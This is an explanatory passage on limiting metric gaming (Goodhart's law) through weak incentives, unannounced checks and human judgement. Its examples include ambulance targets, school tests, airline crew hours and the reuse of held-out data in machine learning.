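Weak incentives are better suited to extremal failure and to work that an indicator omits. In the example of the faulty test, an employer who drew ten names at random from the top 1,000 would get an average ability of about 95, compared with 50 for the ten highest scorers. An organisation can also reward an adequate level instead of the maximum, or stop pushing once the real goal starts to suffer. Stopping in time requires somebody to notice the harm, which is difficult when it is delayed or has other possible causes.

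But weak incentives may mean giving up real improvements. English ambulance services sped up under threat, while Welsh services with the same target and milder consequences did not. Weak incentives also tend to grow stronger. Manheim describes a British phonics test for six-year-olds that researchers had found useful for spotting children at risk of reading problems. It soon became a way to hold schools to account. A limit can also become a target. Manheim quotes Steven Shorrock's example of airlines that tried to get as close as possible to the maximum hours their crews were allowed to work.

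Unannounced checks target people who game a measure. An assessor can keep some measures secret, vary their weights at random or decide after the event which ones to use. Manheim warns that people must still understand the purpose, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. Staff also gradually work out the secret measures by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers who are judged on the results have a reason to leak the details. People may see the system as unfair, and late feedback gives them less chance to improve.

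There is stronger evidence that such checks detect manipulation than that they deter it. Chicago's retest exposed inflated scores, but Wiltshire's ambulance staff went on changing response times after investigators had caught the service doing so. In machine learning, developers test a program on data withheld from its training. The scores provide an independent check the first time, but they become another proxy if developers repeatedly use scores on the same data to choose between versions of the program.

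Human judgement can consider things that scores leave out, such as whether a programmer's code will be easy for others to maintain. But it takes time, and Manheim notes that ratings by colleagues can reward people for currying favour or encourage them to undermine each other. Judgement does not remove the effect of high stakes either, as Britain's research assessments showed.

Judgement is most practical when regulators use a measure as one of Bevan and Hood's "tin openers", only to decide where to apply that judgement, because no regulator has the resources to investigate every hospital in detail every month.
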